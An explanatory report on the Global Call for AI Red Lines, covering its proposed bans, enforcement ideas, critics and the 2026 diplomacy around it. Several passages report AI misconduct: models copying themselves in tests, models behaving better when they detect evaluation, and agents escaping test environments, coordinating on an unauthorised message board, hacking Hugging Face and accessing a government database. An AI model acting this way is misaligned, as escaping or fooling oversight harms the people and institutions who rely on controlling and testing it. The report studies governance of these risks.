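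The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed at launch, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed as individuals. By December 2025, CeSIA was reporting 12 Nobel laureates and more than 90 organisations. A 2026 version of the campaign's website counts over 300 individuals and 11 "former heads of state and ministers".

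CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, a job advertisement from May 2026, calls all 11 people in that last category former heads of state. But the names on the website include three former national presidents (Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru) and a former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta. Most of the others had been ministers.

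The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not endorse any particular red line. Its website offers examples but leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The signatories asked for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. The website suggests a more modest timetable, in which by that date either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would announce that they were starting them.

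### Uses and behaviours

The campaign gives examples of two kinds of red line. Red lines on use restrict people and organisations, for example by forbidding governments to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance. Red lines on behaviour apply to the system itself, whatever its user wants. They would prohibit it from helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction, for example, or from replicating itself without human authorisation.

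Segerie and the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the difference between red lines on AI use and red lines on AI behaviour in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. Both kinds can address the same harm. A ban on using AI for public surveillance punishes people who break it but leaves the technology capable of surveillance. A behavioural red line would require an AI agent to refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asked for security reasons or someone tried to jailbreak it.

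Bans on use resemble existing law, and some have precedents. The US and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and UNESCO's member states have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Behavioural lines are harder because a developer has to show in advance that a system will not cross them.

The website's example of a red line would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. Segerie and Russell considered a ban on self-replication easier to define than one on "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions. To define the line precisely, they proposed describing one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them.

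A ban on AI self-replication would presumably allow evolutionary algorithms, in which small programs copy themselves thousands of times inside one experiment. Critics of the Call pointed out that a carelessly worded ban would cover these too. The ban would prohibit a model from copying itself to a server outside its developer's control and continuing to run there. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat a coding agent that a company allows to rent servers and that starts ten more copies of itself to finish a job sooner. The general permission to rent servers might be enough, or a person might have to approve each copy.

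They would also have to choose whether to ban models from copying themselves or to ban models that are able to. The website's wording bans the ability. Researchers had reported in December 2024 that existing models could copy themselves in a test environment, so the line, read literally, might have outlawed models in use when the Call appeared.

Testers could then measure self-replication by putting a model in a sealed network and recording whether it manages to obtain its own files, find another machine, install itself and stay running. They would need to test the model both with an instruction to replicate, to measure ability, and without one, to see whether it does so unprompted. Someone would then have to set a pass mark. Segerie and Russell argued that a low average failure rate would not be enough, because hackers and researchers deliberately search for the rare prompt that causes a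 failure.

Passing such a test does not prove that a model will stay within a red line, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Segerie and Russell asked whether developers could prove this about their language models, and answered, "probably they cannot". One of their two reasons was that nobody can trace why these models do what they do.

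A treaty on AI behaviour would therefore run into the problem that interpretability research is meant to solve. Segerie and Russell proposed putting the burden of proof on the developer. The operator of a nuclear plant must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the plant, and a regulator doesn't lower the standard because the operator hasn't worked out how to meet it. Developers who could not show that a system was safe enough would have to design a different kind of system whose safety they could verify.

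### Who would enforce a red line

The campaign proposes enforcement at three levels. An international treaty would set common rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving to a more lenient country. National governments would write those rules into law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and penalise violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would develop standard tests and check compliance independently. Under a red line on self-replication, for example, the treaty would define an unauthorised copy, the technical body would run or check the tests, and a national regulator would refuse to license a model that failed them.

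The website suggests that the existing international network of government AI safety institutes could do part of the inspectors' job. It leaves open what access inspectors would have to a company's models and what would happen to a powerful country that refused to let them in.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint about the call is that it is vague. People can sign a demand for red lines without agreeing on a single one, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of agreement about what to ban. The organisers answer that red lines are the lowest common denominator between states, and that the states themselves must work out the details. This is reasonable as diplomacy, since governments are more likely to join talks whose outcome is still open, but it postpones the hardest part, which is agreeing on those details. Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not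 fully endorse the call's use of the word "soon", but signed because too little had been done about the risks.

Some people in AI safety were disappointed that the Call does not mention human extinction. The organisers hesitated for a long time before leaving it out, because they believed it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They also thought "meaningful human control" was more concrete for policymakers, and that its loss would come before most of the worst outcomes. The signatories include many people outside AI research, which gives some support to the organisers' belief about who would sign, though nobody can know who would have refused a blunter text.

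A related criticism is that the examples include no ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organisers replied that the red line on self-improvement would stop precursors to superintelligence. That depends heavily on how self-improvement is defined. AI companies already use AI to write code and assist research, and an employee who approves everything might satisfy a rule that only requires human approval.

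The campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can cooperate. But that treaty had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. The organisers said they knew this history and had asked for enforcement because of it. They thought that even an inspectorate able to visit AI companies would help tremendously. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign's website also cites, is a better precedent because it created a body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles. But AI models would be harder to account for than chemical shells, which inspectors can count and destroy, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them.

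Another concern is that red lines would stop innovation. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society raised this with the physicist Anthony Aguirre on the UN panel with Segerie. Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and that countries had worked together before to prevent the worst uses of nuclear technology. The website also promises that red lines would let safe innovation continue.

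How much innovation could continue under red lines depends on the standard of proof. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons would cost companies almost nothing. But if developers had to prove that a model could never replicate itself or help make a biological weapon, and Segerie and Russell were right that they probably can't, a strict regulator would have to keep today's leading language models off the market. Segerie and Russell accepted this because they thought safety requirements should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can currently achieve. Many of the governments the campaign hoped to persuade were unlikely to agree.

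## The red-lines campaign and its end-of-2026 deadline

In December 2025, three months after the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, CeSIA was still looking for a government to take it up. CeSIA appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. It wanted at least $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and about $400,000 for the whole year, to pay for staff, trips to the UN in New York and Geneva, workshops and advice from professional lobbyists. Other organisations active at the UN had said they would not work on red lines, and CeSIA expected the Call to lose its value quickly if nobody followed it up.

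Nine days before the appeal closed, donors had given nothing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had recommended a much bigger grant of $2 million over two years, but none of that money had arrived. By May 2026 CeSIA was advertising three jobs, so it had presumably found funds.

### The plan and its seven levels of success

CeSIA's plan had a technical track and a diplomatic one. On the technical track, it would bring AI companies' safety teams together to agree on common risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI had set its threshold for the acceleration of AI research at five times the normal pace and Anthropic had set its own at two, so a model that tripled the pace would have obliged Anthropic to act but not OpenAI. In its job advertisement, CeSIA compared the situation to banking before the 2008 crash, when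 banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed.

Company staff at a pilot workshop in October 2024 had already agreed that thresholds needed harmonising. CeSIA hoped regulators would then write the common thresholds into their guidance, starting with the part of the EU's Code of Practice that lets each company choose how much risk to accept.

For the diplomatic track, CeSIA needed a champion state, meaning a government willing to push for a UN General Assembly resolution on red lines. Its first choice was France, which would chair the G7 in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. If no champion came forward, CeSIA would concentrate on thresholds. If companies refused to align their thresholds, it would press regulators to impose common ones. If geopolitical tensions got in the way, it would work with a smaller group of willing states.

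CeSIA also set out in advance what would count as success.

| Level | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Understanding | CeSIA documents its work and shares what it learns |
| 2. Awareness | Senior diplomats, ministers and heads of state know more about AI risks |
| 3. Policy norm | Major forums or AI companies take up the idea that countries should coordinate risk thresholds |
| 4. Technical readiness | Better-defined thresholds are ready for use |
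| 5. Lab harmonisation | Safety-conscious companies align their thresholds |
| 6. Political agreement | A G7 statement or UN resolution mentions red lines |
| 7. Hard resolution | A UN resolution opens negotiations by the end of 2026 |

Level 1, the lowest level, would be hard to miss because it depends only on CeSIA. Even the highest level falls short of the enforced agreement that the Call's signatories had demanded by the same date. Jérôme Barbier, a consultant on UN diplomacy and one of the project's advisers, wrote that the plan had a "significant chance of success" if it got enough money and sustained effort.

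### Workshops in Delhi, Paris and London

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Segerie convened a workshop on defining unacceptable AI risks, with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. The summit's declaration took a different approach, with its signatories recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, also takes note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading access to AI. Stuart Russell, who had written about red lines with Segerie, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build on them with binding ones.

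The same month, Segerie took part in a workshop held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. CeSIA had planned to use the event to seek a consensus on risk thresholds among civil-society organisations, but Segerie reports a consensus on the "political bottlenecks for AI red lines", meaning the obstacles to them.

In March, CeSIA and the research organisation FAR.AI brought representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers together in London, where they compared their risk thresholds and discussed harmonising them. This meeting was the most likely to lead to level 5, but Segerie doesn't mention any company changing a threshold afterwards. His account of all three workshops comes from his CV. Since people list their successes in a CV, he would probably have included an agreed threshold if there had been one when he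 wrote it.

According to his CV, Segerie is also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium that studies the risk of harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice. He works on risk modelling, which means working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm and how likely that is. This is a less conspicuous route to common thresholds, but a regulator needs this kind of work before it can define one, and the AI Office has legal authority that a workshop lacks.

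### The G7 and the Global Dialogue

CeSIA made a modest request for the G7 summit, which France hosted at Évian in June. It asked the leaders to commit to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, for use after an extreme warning shot (an incident that reveals a much larger danger) or after someone crossed a red line. The request did not call for an immediate slowdown.

The G7 leaders gave the job of responding to advanced AI mainly to their finance ministers and central bank governors, citing the rapid progress of the most capable models in their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). These officials were to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give other countries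 access to advanced American models rather than slow those models down.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists no G7 outcome on red lines or a slowdown. The outcome closest to the campaign's examples was a promise of coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines names as a use to prohibit. France had invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The talks on AI centred on supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure.

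French voters may have been more receptive than those at the summit. In a poll that CeSIA commissioned from OpinionWay, 42% of respondents wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, and 8% wanted to speed it up. CeSIA called the gap between citizens and institutions "underexploited". However, people who want AI to slow down do not necessarily support a treaty, and a poll does not show how much people care about the issue when they vote.

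In July all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CeSIA had hoped to organise a public consultation on red lines there or to get them onto the agenda. The dialogue had four themes, including safe AI and human oversight, but none was about prohibitions. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the meeting, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked help with building AI capacity first. This is a serious difficulty for the campaign, because only governments can adopt a treaty and many of them were more worried about missing out on AI.

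Two of the Call's best-known supporters, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, were prominent in Geneva as co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's evidence. The dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, after the Call's deadline, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

### September at the United Nations

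CeSIA had chosen the September 2026 General Assembly as the place for a resolution on red lines. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, started the initiative (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and included the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and France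 did not sign, and Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The leaders wanted companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory pre-deployment testing. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

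That last request is close to the campaign's thinking, and even closer to what CeSIA had wanted from the G7. It is enough for level 3, because heads of government had now publicly treated capability thresholds as an international matter, but it falls short of level 6. The declaration is neither a G7 statement nor a UN resolution, and it does not use the words "red line". If a model crossed a threshold, states would meet, but the leaders did not say where to set any threshold or what the states at the meeting would have to do.

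Two days later France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting was a briefing rather than a negotiation. France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter of international security and therefore part of the Council's job.

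Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". American domestic policy was consistent with this. In June President Trump had signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, one of the main ways the campaign wants national governments to enforce red lines. Later that month, as Tanner and colleagues report, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, more than signed the declaration in September.

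NYU CIC describes China's position at the Council as the opposite of the American one. China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. A country can therefore support an international body without accepting limits on its own models, and China, like the United States, did not join the September declaration.

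The two countries did reach what NYU CIC calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents. The deal gives some support to the campaign's premise that rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters, but it also suggests that they may prefer to negotiate directly with each other. If so, a General Assembly resolution would matter less than CeSIA had assumed.

### The Paris declaration and the Manchester Compact

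On 9 November France hosted its own meeting, with about 50 participants. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments included France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and a public repository of evaluation methods and results. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

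Some of these commitments are more concrete than anything in the September declaration, and company participation again fits level 3, which CeSIA had said a joint statement by developers could satisfy. But the text commits developers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so a company could face strict limits in one country and none in another. Being able to shut a system down is also different from agreeing on when to do so.

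Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA said the declaration was weak. The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and setting them was the whole purpose of CeSIA's technical track. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The British government wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called this the "Manchester Compact". "We need to draw a line in the sand" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) describes an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter,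 December 2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. The drawback is that regulators cannot enforce principles without national law behind them.

| Text | Limits on AI | Checks and enforcement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Call, September 2025 | Prohibitions, which states would define | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | End of 2026 |
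| Declaration of 21 September 2026 | No prohibitions; states would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold | Independent evaluation, and perhaps an international institution | None |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | No shared limits; developers must be able to shut models down | National authorities and independent evaluators | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Humans must keep control of AI | Independent checks | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

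With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there was no sign of a UN resolution on red lines, or of a group of states opening negotiations on them. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). CeSIA seems to have adjusted its expectations by May, when it gave itself 18 months, until about November 2027, to build the capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones.

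### How much did the Call contribute?

CeSIA can show that it got officials and companies to discuss red lines, but it's much harder to show that the discussions affected what governments later signed. The best circumstantial evidence is Segerie's list of participants at the Delhi workshop. Of the five countries that sent officials, three (Canada, Denmark and Singapore) had leaders among the September signatories, as did the European Commission. However, a government that sends someone to a workshop on AI red lines is probably already interested in the subject. Norway and Finland, which started the declaration, are not on the list.

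In the September text, the leaders gave as their reason that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) also attributes the interest in AI at the General Assembly to such incidents and to warnings from company insiders.

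France is a more difficult case. CeSIA had picked it as a champion, briefed French policymakers and presented its work twice at the French Senate, once in front of the minister for AI. France then convened the Security Council and hosted the Paris meeting. But the French government had already made AI summits part of its diplomacy by February 2025, seven months before the Call, and it did not take up red lines at the G7. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version of the Paris declaration, credits five earlier efforts, including the company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 and the September declaration, but does not mention the Global Call for AI Red Lines among them.

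A petition can also work indirectly, by making an idea familiar before politicians need it, and nobody would expect a diplomatic text to acknowledge that. The September leaders' interest in thresholds and verification could have come from such influence, but it could just as easily have come from the Seoul commitments, which were made more than a year before the Call.

The incidents did support one part of CeSIA's plan. CeSIA had wanted the G7 to prepare in June for a coordinated response to a warning shot, and the attack on Hugging Face came the following month. Governments had no agreed way to decide whether that attack was extreme enough to justify a slowdown.
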